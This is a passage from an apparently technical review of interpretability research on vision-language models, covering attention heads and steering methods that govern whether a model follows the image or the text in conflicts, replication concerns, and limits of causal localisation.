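*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) looks for conflicts inside each head. It splits a head's effect on the next word into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens, and estimates both with one normal run and one gradient calculation. If both parts push the word's score in the same direction, the method leaves the head alone. If they push in opposite directions, it can turn down the text part while keeping the image part intact, which is a gentler edit than zeroing the whole head.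 The method therefore favours the image by design. Across five benchmarks, it reduced hallucination errors with limited impact on overall performance.

### Changing the target during a reply

All the edits described so far favour one source for a whole reply, but some replies need both, as when a user asks how a photograph and its caption differ. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tested such replies using pictures whose captions give the wrong spatial relation, such as a zebra facing away from the photographer when the picture shows it facing towards them. The model had to state the relation in the image and then the one in the text.

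Gupta and colleagues multiply the attention to one source by a factor $\beta$ after the softmax, in all layers and heads, and rescale the weights to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding $\ln \beta$ to that source's scores before the softmax, so it's the same kind of edit as the offset of Pan and colleagues. If a source has a share $A$ of the attention, its new share is larger by a factor of

$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{(1-A) + \beta A}$$

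$\gamma$ worked best at about 11 for LLaVA-OneVision and 13 for Qwen2.5-VL. Raising a share of 0.05 to 0.55, for example, takes a $\beta$ of about 23, or an offset of 3.1 before the softmax.

They boost the image only at the first token of the image's relation and the text only at the first token of the text's relation. The table shows the percentage of replies that got both relations right.

| Model | Normal | Image boosted throughout | Each source boosted at its own token |
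|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

Boosting attention to the image throughout the reply predictably hurt the half that describes the text, but in both 7B models it also made the description of the image worse. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on the image's relation fell from 55.7% to 29.0%. A head that attends mostly to the image has less attention left for the instruction and the words the model has just written. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to earlier output in another task, models got stuck in loops such as "the fruit the fruit".

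Timing the edit helped most in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which attends mainly to the text even while describing the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already shifts its attention to the right source at the right moment, so it had less to gain. The method requires knowing when each relation is about to start, which is fairly easy here because the prompt prescribes the sentence. In free conversation, some other component would have to predict which source the next word should come from. Selecting heads isn't always necessary, since editing all of them for only one token can work well.

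### Control with a single vector

Several groups steer the residual stream instead of individual heads. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* develops a "stateless offset vector" that moves answers towards the image or the text without retraining.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) builds vectors for conflicts between an image and a model's memory. It uses pairs of prompts like those of Lietzow and colleagues, where one prompt asks about the recoloured object in the picture and the other asks about such objects in general. The difference between the model's internal vectors for the two prompts gives a direction from memory to image, which the researchers apply at the last token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead add their vector at every token and keep adding it while the model writes, because the visual information is spread over hundreds of image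 tokens.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, train the direction instead of computing it from averages. They first fine-tuned six models to follow instructions such as "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image", because the original models rarely obeyed both for the same picture. They then used activation patching to find the layers where the fine-tuned models settle on a source, and trained a direction $u$ of length one in that region. To steer the original model, they replace the part of the last token's vector $h$ that lies along $u$ with a constant $c$:

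$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

One value of $c$ makes the model follow the image and another makes it follow memory, so the prompt no longer has to include an instruction about which source to use. For example, if $u \cdot h$ is 2 for some prompt, the experimenter might set it to 6 for the image or −4 for memory. The part of $h$ orthogonal to $u$ stays the same.

The paper's measure, paired accuracy, counts an item as correct only if the model ranks the image's answer higher when it should follow the image and the memorised answer higher when it should not. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%.

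| Method | Paired accuracy, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Original model with instructions | 14.7 |
| Random direction, no instructions | 5.9 |
| Learned direction, no instructions | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned model with instructions | 52.7 |

The original models scored low mostly because they gave the same answer under both instructions. They followed the image on 45.7% of items when told to and ignored it on 68.9% when told to. If these successes were independent, the models would succeed under both instructions on about 31% of items, roughly twice the actual share.

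The learned direction more than doubles the score from instructions, even though the researchers trained it on only one of five kinds of question. Li and colleagues claim only that training can find a direction that controls the choice of source. Their result doesn't show that the original model uses this direction to make that choice. The random direction is a weak control because it wasn't trained. A direction trained for an unrelated task, such as changing the length of the answer, would be a better comparison.

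How well steering works also seems to depend on which source a model already tends to follow. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) found it far easier to reinforce that tendency than to make the model follow the other source. The head-steering results on MC² fit this pattern. Of the four models, the three that leaned towards the text before the edit were the hardest to steer towards the image.

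### Cost at inference

Pan and colleagues measured the average time per request on MC², in seconds, when steering towards the image.

| Model | Normal | Prompt sentence | Steering vector | 30 heads | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.383 | 0.400 | 0.738 | 0.491 | 2.123 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.662 | 0.960 | 2.398 |
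| InternVL3-8B | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.906 | 2.585 |

Steering 30 heads increases running time by 19% to 42%. It barely changes peak memory in the Qwen models but raises it by about 3 to 3.6 GiB in the other two. The steering vector adds almost no time per token. Its running time is high for Qwen2.5-VL-7B because the replies are longer, averaging 21.6 tokens instead of 7.5.

These times don't include the adaptive version's two extra runs for detecting conflicts. A user who only needs the trusted source's answer can get it from one of those runs, which processes a shorter prompt than the normal model does.

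## Whether different studies find the same heads

Hua and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both name individual heads in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, and none of the names match.

| Head | Label | Depth in the network | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 14 (L11H14) | Router | 43% | Hua and colleagues |
| L12H7 | Image promotion | 46% | Hua and colleagues |
| L13H26 | Caption promotion | 50% | Hua and colleagues |
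| L19H26 | Image promotion | 71% | Hua and colleagues |
| L24H22 | Modality-shared | 89% | Zhang and colleagues |

The depths are correct if both studies count layers from zero, but neither paper states its convention. If one study counts from one instead, its heads would shift by only one layer and one position, so none of the first four heads could be L24H22.

The mismatch is weak evidence of disagreement because the studies name so few heads. Zhang and colleagues name one of their five shared heads, L24H22, and none of the 70 specialised ones. Hua and colleagues plot the top five heads of each class but discuss only four by name. *Beyond Modality Preference* also ranks this model's heads, but it presents the scores as heat maps and gives no head numbers in its text. Jiang and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues ranked the same model's heads too, so a researcher with the full scores from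 all five studies could compare the rankings.

Comparing the top five router heads with the five shared heads would be a useful test, even though the lists are short. Two random lists of five heads out of 784 would share 0.03 heads on average, or 0.06 if both came from the deeper half of the network, so even one match would be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why a router might be in layer 11

Zhang and colleagues place the choice between image and text in deep layers, while Hua and colleagues' router head is less than halfway through the network. The scoring rules alone could explain this difference, because attribution misses heads that act only through later layers and scaling doesn't. If L11H14 passes later heads information about which source the user asked for, it could score near zero by attribution and still have a large effect when amplified.

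If so, L11H14 and L24H22 could be two steps of one process. A researcher could test this by amplifying L11H14 and checking whether L24H22 then contributes more to the answer margin. But Hua and colleagues edit the last token, and that can't affect the earlier instruction tokens, where Zhang and colleagues score their heads, so the researcher would need to amplify L11H14 at the instruction tokens or score L24H22 at the last token.

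Even "the last token" refers to different tokens in different studies. Hua and colleagues add "Answer:" after the start of the model's turn and edit at the end of that word. The prompts in *Beyond Modality Preference* end with a request for a short answer, followed by the model's usual chat formatting. A head computes a separate output at every position, so it could matter at one of these tokens and have no effect at the other.

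The prompts also name the source in different ways. Hua and colleagues name it in the question itself ("What does the caption say?" or "What is in the image?"). Zhang and colleagues keep the question the same ("How many people are there?") and name the source in a separate sentence. A head that responds to the wording of the question could therefore look like a router in the first study but have little effect in the second.

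Another possibility is that L11H14 helps the model choose from a list. Hua and colleagues offer five possible answers in every prompt, and a head that made the model better at matching the question to an option would help under both instructions. The example prompt that Zhang and colleagues show has no such list. Repeating the scaling experiment without the options would be an easy way to test this.

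### Whether the heads work on other datasets

Hua and colleagues identified the heads using Pascal VOC, then amplified three of them tenfold on all five datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The column headings "Image" and "caption" refer to the source the model was asked about.

| Dataset | Router: image | Router: caption | Image head: image | Image head: caption | Caption head: image | Caption head: caption |
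|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | +3.5 | +6.3 | +4.6 | −31.0 | −18.3 | +10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | +9.9 | −0.2 | +12.9 | −7.7 | −9.7 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +9.1 | −0.8 | +10.1 | −9.4 | −7.0 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet100 | +3.0 | +1.6 | +4.5 | −18.6 | −18.0 | +8.6 |
| CUB-Color | +1.4 | −4.9 | +3.7 | −34.6 | −19.1 | +17.5 |

The two promotion heads transfer very well. All 20 results for these heads have the expected sign, and some effects are larger on CUB-Color than on Pascal VOC.

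The router head's results are more mixed. Amplifying it improved accuracy on image questions in every dataset, but on caption questions only in Pascal VOC and ImageNet100. Hua and colleagues attribute the small losses on the CIFAR sets to a ceiling, since the unedited model already answers over 98% of those caption questions correctly. That is reasonable, but it means the CIFAR sets can't show whether the head helps with captions. Outside the dataset used to find the head, the only evidence that it helps with both sources is a 1.6-point gain on ImageNet100.

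On CUB-Color, the head lowered accuracy on caption questions from 78.1% to 73.2%. Hua and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen2.5-VL is not very good at naming the birds' colours from the picture alone. That explanation doesn't fit well, because accuracy fell on questions about the caption but rose slightly on questions about the picture. CUB-Color is also the only one of the five datasets that asks about an attribute instead of an object, so the head's effect may depend on the kind of question. MMCD, which also asks about colours, could test this without the difficulty of judging a bird's main colour.

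The router is still clearly different from an image promotion head. On the four datasets not used to find them, the router raised accuracy on image questions by an average of 5.9 points and lowered it on caption questions by 1.1. The image promotion head raised accuracy on image questions by 7.8 points and lowered it on caption questions by 17.6. The router is therefore more useful, with about three quarters of the gain and a much smaller loss, even if it doesn't reliably help with captions.

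All five datasets use almost the same prompt, with a one-line caption and five options, so the experiment shows transfer to new pictures and labels but did not test transfer to paragraphs of text, open questions or longer answers.

### One router against five shared heads

Amplifying L11H14 alone improved the model's answers on several datasets, but Zhang and colleagues found that amplifying their five shared heads had no significant effect. The first version of their paper calls these heads "arbitration hubs" that apply the instruction regardless of modality, which is very close to the definition of a router. One would therefore expect amplifying all five to help at least as much as amplifying L11H14 alone.

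Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies report their results. Zhang and colleagues test only items the model got wrong, whereas Hua and colleagues report accuracy on all items. Dividing the router's gain by the share of items the model originally got wrong makes the results more comparable. On CIFAR-10, for example, the model failed on 65.5% of image questions, so a gain of 9.9 points is a net recovery of 15% of those failures.

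| Dataset, image questions | Originally wrong (%) | Gain (points) | Net share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.5 | 9.9 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 13% |
| ImageNet100 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 26% |
| CUB-Color | 40.6 | 1.4 | 3% |

The head may have fixed more failures than this, because the gain is net of any answers it broke. But recoveries of 3% to 26% are well below the nearly 60% that Zhang and colleagues achieved with their full group of heads. They plot the result for the shared heads but don't give the number, so the two studies may have found effects of similar size and described them differently.

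The way the researchers chose the heads also favours the router. Hua and colleagues picked heads for further tests because amplifying them improved the answers. Zhang and colleagues picked heads by their contribution to the margin in a normal run, without checking whether increasing it would help. Heads that contribute a lot when the model succeeds may contribute too little when it fails for amplification to help.

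Swapping the heads between the experiments would be the most direct test. Amplifying L11H14 at the instruction tokens on the failed MC² items would show whether it does better than the five shared heads. Amplifying each shared head at the last token on Pascal VOC would show whether any of them meets the definition of a router.

### How stable a ranking from ten items is

The heads that *Beyond Modality Preference* selects from ten MC² items also steer the models on MMCD, CLASH and CorrelationQA. These three datasets differ in format much more than the five that Hua and colleagues used.

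The edit transfers across datasets, but this is weaker evidence that the same heads matter on every dataset, since steering all the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B worked about as well on MC² as steering only the selected ones. The selected heads worked better than random heads, but that comparison covers only this model and dataset. Repeating it on the other three datasets would show whether the advantage transfers. A researcher could also rank the heads separately on each dataset and measure how much the lists overlap.

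Besides the heat maps for Qwen3-VL-8B, the paper includes maps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B. These use samples of three to ten items, and the strongest heads again appear in similar places throughout. Several already stand out with three items.

The maps could make the ranking look more stable than it is. If each larger sample includes the smaller one, three of the ten items are the same, so the two maps must partly agree. The maps also draw attention to the few strongest heads, but the edit uses 30. It would be far more informative to report how many heads are shared by lists of 30 from two separate samples, since two random lists would share only about one head in a model with 784. Jiang and colleagues did this with halves of a much larger sample and found an overlap of about 65% to 80%.

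Instability near the bottom of the list may not matter much for steering, because the method edits low-scoring heads more weakly. It matters more for the claim that these particular 30 heads determine whether the model follows the image or the text. According to the paper, it's unclear whether the heads would transfer to very different domains or real-world tasks.

Zhang and colleagues checked stability in another way, but not for single heads. They repeated their attention knockouts with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the data and with two other wordings of the instruction, such as "Focus on the textual context; ignore visual content." The main routes stayed the same. Ranking the heads again with different wordings would show whether L24H22 responds to the request itself or to one way of phrasing it.

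### Which findings hold in more than one model

Results about routes between groups of tokens cover more models than results about individual heads.

| Finding | Study | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image information reaches the answer mostly through text tokens | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Cutting routes into the instruction tokens reduces modality following | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, InternVL3-14B, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny |
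| Deep attention separates the two answers | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B |
| Blocking or amplifying top-ranked heads changes which source wins | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Scaling a single head reveals routers and promotion heads | Hua and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Steering 30 heads works towards either source | *Beyond Modality Preference* | Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL3-8B |
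| Selected heads steer better than random ones | *Beyond Modality Preference* | Qwen3-VL-8B |

Zhang and colleagues say that their findings generalise to other models, but their additional experiments only separate attention from MLPs. They report blocking and amplifying individual heads only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny is a useful addition because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the network's MLPs. However, the results on it support only the claim about instruction tokens, not the claim that a small share of heads determines the choice. The routes also vary somewhat in depth. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B were slightly more sensitive than Qwen2.5-VL-7B to cuts in shallower layers.

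The four models in *Beyond Modality Preference* all build on language models from the Qwen family, so they are less independent than their names suggest. The version of LLaVA-OneVision it used has a Qwen2 language model, and InternVL3-8B shares its language backbone with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence across families, since removing driving heads also reduced errors in LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. However, the heads they identified respond to false premises, not to instructions about sources.

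Hua and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-VL for their head analysis because it usually follows the requested source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often describe the image even when the prompt asks about the caption. Those models may lack router heads, or they may have them but other parts of the model override them. Amplifying a router could help only in the second case.

Head 14 in layer 11 of one model normally has no special relation to head 14 in layer 11 of another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B may be an exception because they share a backbone. If L11H14 acted as a router in both, it might have taken on that role during text-only training, before either model learned to use images. Running the experiment on the text-only model, with two conflicting passages instead of an image and a caption, would test this.

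### Whether a head has one role

The studies sort heads into classes, but a head can carry information from more than one source. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), Li, Chen and Tong report that some heads in text-only models serve both the prompt's context and the model's memory, which complicates the earlier division into memory heads and in-context heads. *Beyond Modality Preference* describes their method as steering heads with "superposed signals".

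A head that draws on both image and text would get very different scores from different procedures. Suppose a head divides its attention evenly between the bench photograph and its caption, and adds 1 to the score of "two" and 1 to the score of "three". The margin between the two answers doesn't change, so attribution gives the head a score of 0. Multiplying the head's output by ten still adds the same amount to both scores and leaves the margin unchanged.

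Now suppose that when the caption is removed, the head reads only the photograph and adds 2 to "two". When the photograph is removed instead, it reads only the caption and adds 2 to "three". Replacing the head's output with its output from either single-source run moves the margin by 2 toward that source's answer, so the patching score in *Beyond Modality Preference* is 2. A head like this could be at the top of one study's list and missing from the others, even if none of the studies contains an error.

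The type of edit also matters in this example. Amplifying this head's output is useless, but shifting its attention towards the photograph would make it support "two". If the instruction itself shifted the head's attention to the requested source, the head would be a router. So the difference between a mixed head and a router may just be how strongly the instruction affects what the head attends to.

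L11H14 doesn't fit the same class on every dataset. On Pascal VOC, amplifying it helps with both sources, as the definition of a router requires. On CUB-Color, amplifying it helps a little with the image and hurts with the caption, as expected of a weak image promotion head. It is therefore safest to use a label like "router" only to describe what a head does at a given token on a given set of prompts.

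### What a direct replication would need

A replication should start by confirming how the heads are numbered. Amplifying L19H26 tenfold at the last token should lower caption accuracy on Pascal VOC from 86.0% to 55.0%, a drop large enough to distinguish the right head from its neighbours. If the researcher counts from zero and doesn't see this drop, they can try counting from one.

The next step is to vary the differences between the studies one at a time in the same model. Combining the two sets of prompts (Pascal VOC and MC²), two positions (the instruction tokens and the last token) and two scoring rules (attribution and scaling) gives eight rankings of the model's heads. If the top heads change mainly with the position, the studies probably found heads that act at different stages. If they change mainly with the prompts, the heads are more specific to a task than their names suggest.

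Attribution takes little enough compute to run on every head in all four combinations of prompts and positions. Scaling takes more, so it makes sense to test only heads that at least one study ranks highly. Zhang and colleagues' two lists contain 75 different heads, the top five heads in each of Hua and colleagues' classes add at most 15 more, and *Beyond Modality Preference* adds at most 30. Testing 120 heads at 20 factors on 200 prompts takes 480,000 edited runs. Doing so for all four combinations takes just under two million, which is fewer than the three million needed to test every head in only one combination.

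The researcher should keep every item, including those the model answered incorrectly, and publish the scores of all 784 heads in a file. All three groups have released their code, which should make it easier to recover the original prompts and rankings.

To interpret the overlap between two methods, a researcher also needs to know how consistent each method is, which can be measured by ranking the heads separately on two halves of the data. If 70% of each method's top 30 heads are the same in both halves, a 60% overlap between the methods would be close to the best one could expect, while a 10% overlap would mean that they really select different heads.

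## What control over heads says about model transparency

The first version of *Instruction Anchor*, from February 2026, claims to "establish the causal necessity and sufficiency" of the selected heads and presents the work as "a principled foundation for enhancing model transparency". In the revision, Zhang and colleagues claim "functional specificity" for the heads and "a mechanistic account of modality following".

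The evidence fits the revised wording better. The model still followed many text instructions with 40 of the heads blocked, so they aren't strictly necessary. Amplifying them left many failures unfixed, so they aren't strictly sufficient either.

Functional specificity means that the heads matter more for choosing a source than for other tasks. The small losses on general benchmarks support this, although the researchers blocked fewer heads in those tests. "A mechanistic account" fairly describes their results on the routes into the instruction tokens. It overstates their results on the heads, because the experiments show which heads push towards the requested answer but not how those heads use the instruction. The researchers leave a finer analysis, down to individual neurons, to future work.

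### Five claims that go by one name

"Transparency" can refer to at least five different claims. The table shows what someone would learn from each about the bench question when the instruction names the image.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Where someone can change the behaviour | Amplifying these heads makes the model answer "two" |
| How the computation runs | The word "image" in the instruction makes these heads read the photograph instead of the caption |
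| Why the model gave a particular answer | It said "three" this time because the caption's signal was stronger than the photograph's |
| When the model will fail | It will probably follow the caption if the next photograph is blurred |
| Whether outsiders can check | Another group can repeat the test and get the same result |

Blocking and amplifying heads directly tests only where someone can change the behaviour. These interventions work well, at least for short questions in a few open models. They don't necessarily show how the model normally chooses between image and text, because research on text-only models shows that an edit can work well in a place that has little to do with the original behaviour.

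### Changing an answer without finding its source

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where a model seems to store a fact is also the best layer for changing it. They used GPT-J, a text-only model with 28 layers, and 652 facts it knew, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. They added noise to the vectors for the university's name, which makes "Spain" less likely, and then restored the normal MLP outputs in a window of five layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

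$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If "Spain" has a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after the restoration, the tracing effect is 0.5.

To change a fact, they used ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden". They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

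Tracing was a poor guide to where ROME should edit. The correlation between the tracing effect and how well the edit worked was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of the rest.

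Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers over many others. On the bench question, a late head that normally plays no part in the choice could likewise, if amplified enough, add more to "two" than all the other heads add to "three". Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information, but they see that as a different question from where an edit works best. If so, a successful edit doesn't add evidence that the researchers have found where the behaviour normally happens.

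The steering experiments in *Beyond Modality Preference* call for similar caution, since redirecting all the heads worked almost as well as redirecting the selected 30. But the parallel with ROME is limited, because ROME writes a new answer into the weights, while blocking only removes output a head has already produced. If blocking a head changes the answer, the model was using that head's output in some way.

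The patching scores in *Beyond Modality Preference* also seem to have predicted which heads within a layer would be effective to steer, since steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random heads from the same layers. The random heads may have received weaker edits, though.

A closer equivalent of the GPT-J experiment would amplify each head separately and record the change in the answer margin on every item. A regression could then test whether a head's ranking score predicts that change after controlling for the head's layer. The item-by-item analysis is important because earlier work on GPT-J compared tracing and editing only after averaging over many facts, and the mismatch became clear when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts.

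### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even if 30 heads take part in the choice, blocking and amplifying them does not show what they do. They might fetch the answer from the requested source, suppress the answer from the other source, or write out a choice that earlier layers have already made. In all three cases, blocking the heads would reduce modality following and amplifying them would increase it.

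In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either.

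The researchers first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if the network responded to swapped internal values exactly as the algorithm predicted, which is the same idea as activation patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect match did not show which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

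Applying those counts to a model with seven billion parameters would be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, and some of their results suggest that the problem could be smaller in practice. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A model that has to do thousands of tasks might allow fewer alternative explanations of each one.

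Larger networks had far more explanations, however. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why, which seems right.

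Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that a unique explanation isn't always necessary, and that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Someone who wants a model to follow a medical scan over the notes doesn't need to know whether the heads retrieve one answer or suppress the other. The difference matters more if the model is later fine-tuned or receives unusual inputs, because explanations that fit the test prompts equally well may lead to different predictions in those cases.

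Another reply is to design tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues do this for the instruction tokens in their revision. To rule out an effect of position, they swapped the sentence that names the source with the sentence that asks for a short answer. They also inserted a long, general system prompt, either before the two sentences or between them. In either order, cutting attention from the image and text context to the tokens that name the source did a lot of damage, while cutting it to the request for a short answer did little.

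A similar test could separate heads that fetch an answer from heads that suppress one. On the bench question, a fetching head should raise the score of "two", while a suppressing head should lower the score of "three". The margin combines the two scores, so a study that reports only the margin can't distinguish the two kinds of head.

### What new data and shared benchmarks can settle

Some heads may rank high by luck. Testing them on new data, as Jiang and colleagues and Hua and colleagues did, addresses this well, because heads that ranked high by luck would be very unlikely to keep their effects. But new data can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same results on it.

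Another problem is that each group chooses its own items, cut-off and measure. Shared benchmarks can help with this. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding the components that matter for a task. The other compares methods for finding where a hidden vector stores a particular variable. In a study of modality following, the variable could be which source the instruction names.

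Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding components. The attribution methods include attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate a patch's effect, so the result doesn't directly support Zhang and colleagues' logit-lens scores. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best at finding variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which try to split a vector into interpretable parts, did no better than ordinary neurons.

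*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Participants submitted circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. The organisers measured how faithfully each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour and took the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

Studies of modality following could use the same approach instead of picking one number of heads. For example, an experimenter could select heads with two methods and, for each selection, block all the other heads in the deep layers.

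| Heads kept | Modality following, method A | Modality following, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 75% |
| 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 160 | 90% | 85% |

In this invented example, testing only 40 heads would show no difference between methods A and B. The full curve shows that method B finds a few important heads sooner, while method A finds more of the rest.

Competition entries did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions. It would be easy to add a similar filter to a head ranking by splitting the data in half and keeping only the heads that score high on both halves.

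MIB evaluates language models, so it would need image-text conflicts before it could compare these methods fairly. Even then, it wouldn't remove the ambiguity found in small networks, because all 85 XOR circuits reproduce the network's answers perfectly. A benchmark that gives smaller circuits better scores would rank some of them higher, but a smaller circuit doesn't necessarily describe more accurately how the full network works.

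### Finding the part of an image behind an answer

The best evidence of a practical gain comes from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, in which Ortu and colleagues use heads to find the part of a picture that contradicts what a model knows. They started with 500 strange scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence for each, in this case "The wolf is howling at the". A model should continue with "moon" without the picture and prefer "sun" with it.

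The researchers kept 436 items for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B. They applied the logit lens to every head at the last token and selected the 20 that most consistently favoured the picture's word ("image heads", or counterfactual heads in the paper) and the 20 that most consistently favoured the memorised one ("memory heads", or factual heads in the paper). In LLaVA-NeXT, image heads gave about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with just under 30% for memory heads and 22% for the average head.

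To push the model towards memory, they changed the attention weights at the last token, after the softmax:

$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}} \quad \text{in image heads}$$

$$A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}} \quad \text{in memory heads}$$

They varied $\lambda$ from −3 to 3, where negative values push the model towards the picture, and measured the share of items on which the memorised word scored higher than the picture's word. In LLaVA-NeXT, this share was 27% without an edit and ranged from 16% to 74% with one. In Gemma3, it reached 83% with an edit, and the paper gives the unedited share as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Editing 100 random heads made little difference.

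The effect is large, but the edit is harsh. At $\lambda = 3$, it multiplies the image weights by −2, giving them negative values that a softmax never produces, so the image heads subtract twice what they would normally add from the picture. The average rank of the memorised word among all possible next words also worsened from 3 to 31 in LLaVA-NeXT. The 74% therefore shows that "moon" usually ranked above "sun", but not that the model would usually say "moon". A few very poor ranks could be skewing the average, so it would help to know how often "moon" was the top word.

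Ortu and colleagues also checked whether the image heads just help the model process images. They zeroed these heads' attention to the picture at the last token and asked 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in ordinary photographs. Accuracy stayed at 84% in Gemma3 and 87% in LLaVA-NeXT, but fell to 50% when they removed the picture. They conclude that the heads deal specifically with conflicts.

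That conclusion goes a little too far. Other heads may make up for the missing ones on easy questions. The check also corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, which is weaker than the strongest steering, and a yes-or-no question doesn't require the model to name anything. The heads might just help the model name objects in the picture, whether or not the image and text conflict. Asking the model to finish sentences about ordinary pictures would test this.

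The most useful result comes from removing the patches that the image heads attended to most and measuring how often the model went back to the memorised word. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the top 10–30% of patches greatly increased this rate, which levelled off at about 80%. Removing patches chosen by gradients had less effect, and removing random patches had very little.

For 20 pictures, they also used SAM-3, an image segmentation model, to outline the strange object, such as oranges on an operating table. They then divided the average attention inside the outline by the average attention outside it. For the gradient method, they used the size of the gradients instead of attention. A ratio of 1 means the method doesn't distinguish the object from the background.

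| Model | Image heads | Gradients | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 4.41 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.05 | 1.88 | 1.09 |

Going by the medians in the table, attention has a big advantage over gradients in Gemma3 but only a 9% higher ratio in LLaVA-NeXT. Both differences were statistically significant. Attention also takes less computation to obtain, because a program can save it during a normal run, while gradients require a backward pass.

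This comes closer than the other head experiments to explaining a particular answer. If a model describes a wolf howling at the sun and the map highlights the sun, a person can see which evidence it used. But the maps are less reliable for some pictures. In Gemma3, the ratio was 1.09 or lower for a quarter of the pictures, so those maps barely distinguished the object from the background. The ratio can't be used to check a map without an outline of the right object. A better check would be to blank out the highlighted area and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with another area of equal size.

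The map is also incomplete, because it shows where the evidence came from but not why the model followed the picture instead of its memory. If the model had answered "moon", a map of the picture would not explain that either.

Ortu and colleagues repeated their search on recoloured objects such as a blue strawberry. Of the 20 image heads, 13 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3 had also been found in the original search, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They then steered the models with the newly selected heads, but using the original heads on the new pictures would be a stronger test and take little extra work.

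### Predicting failures on new inputs

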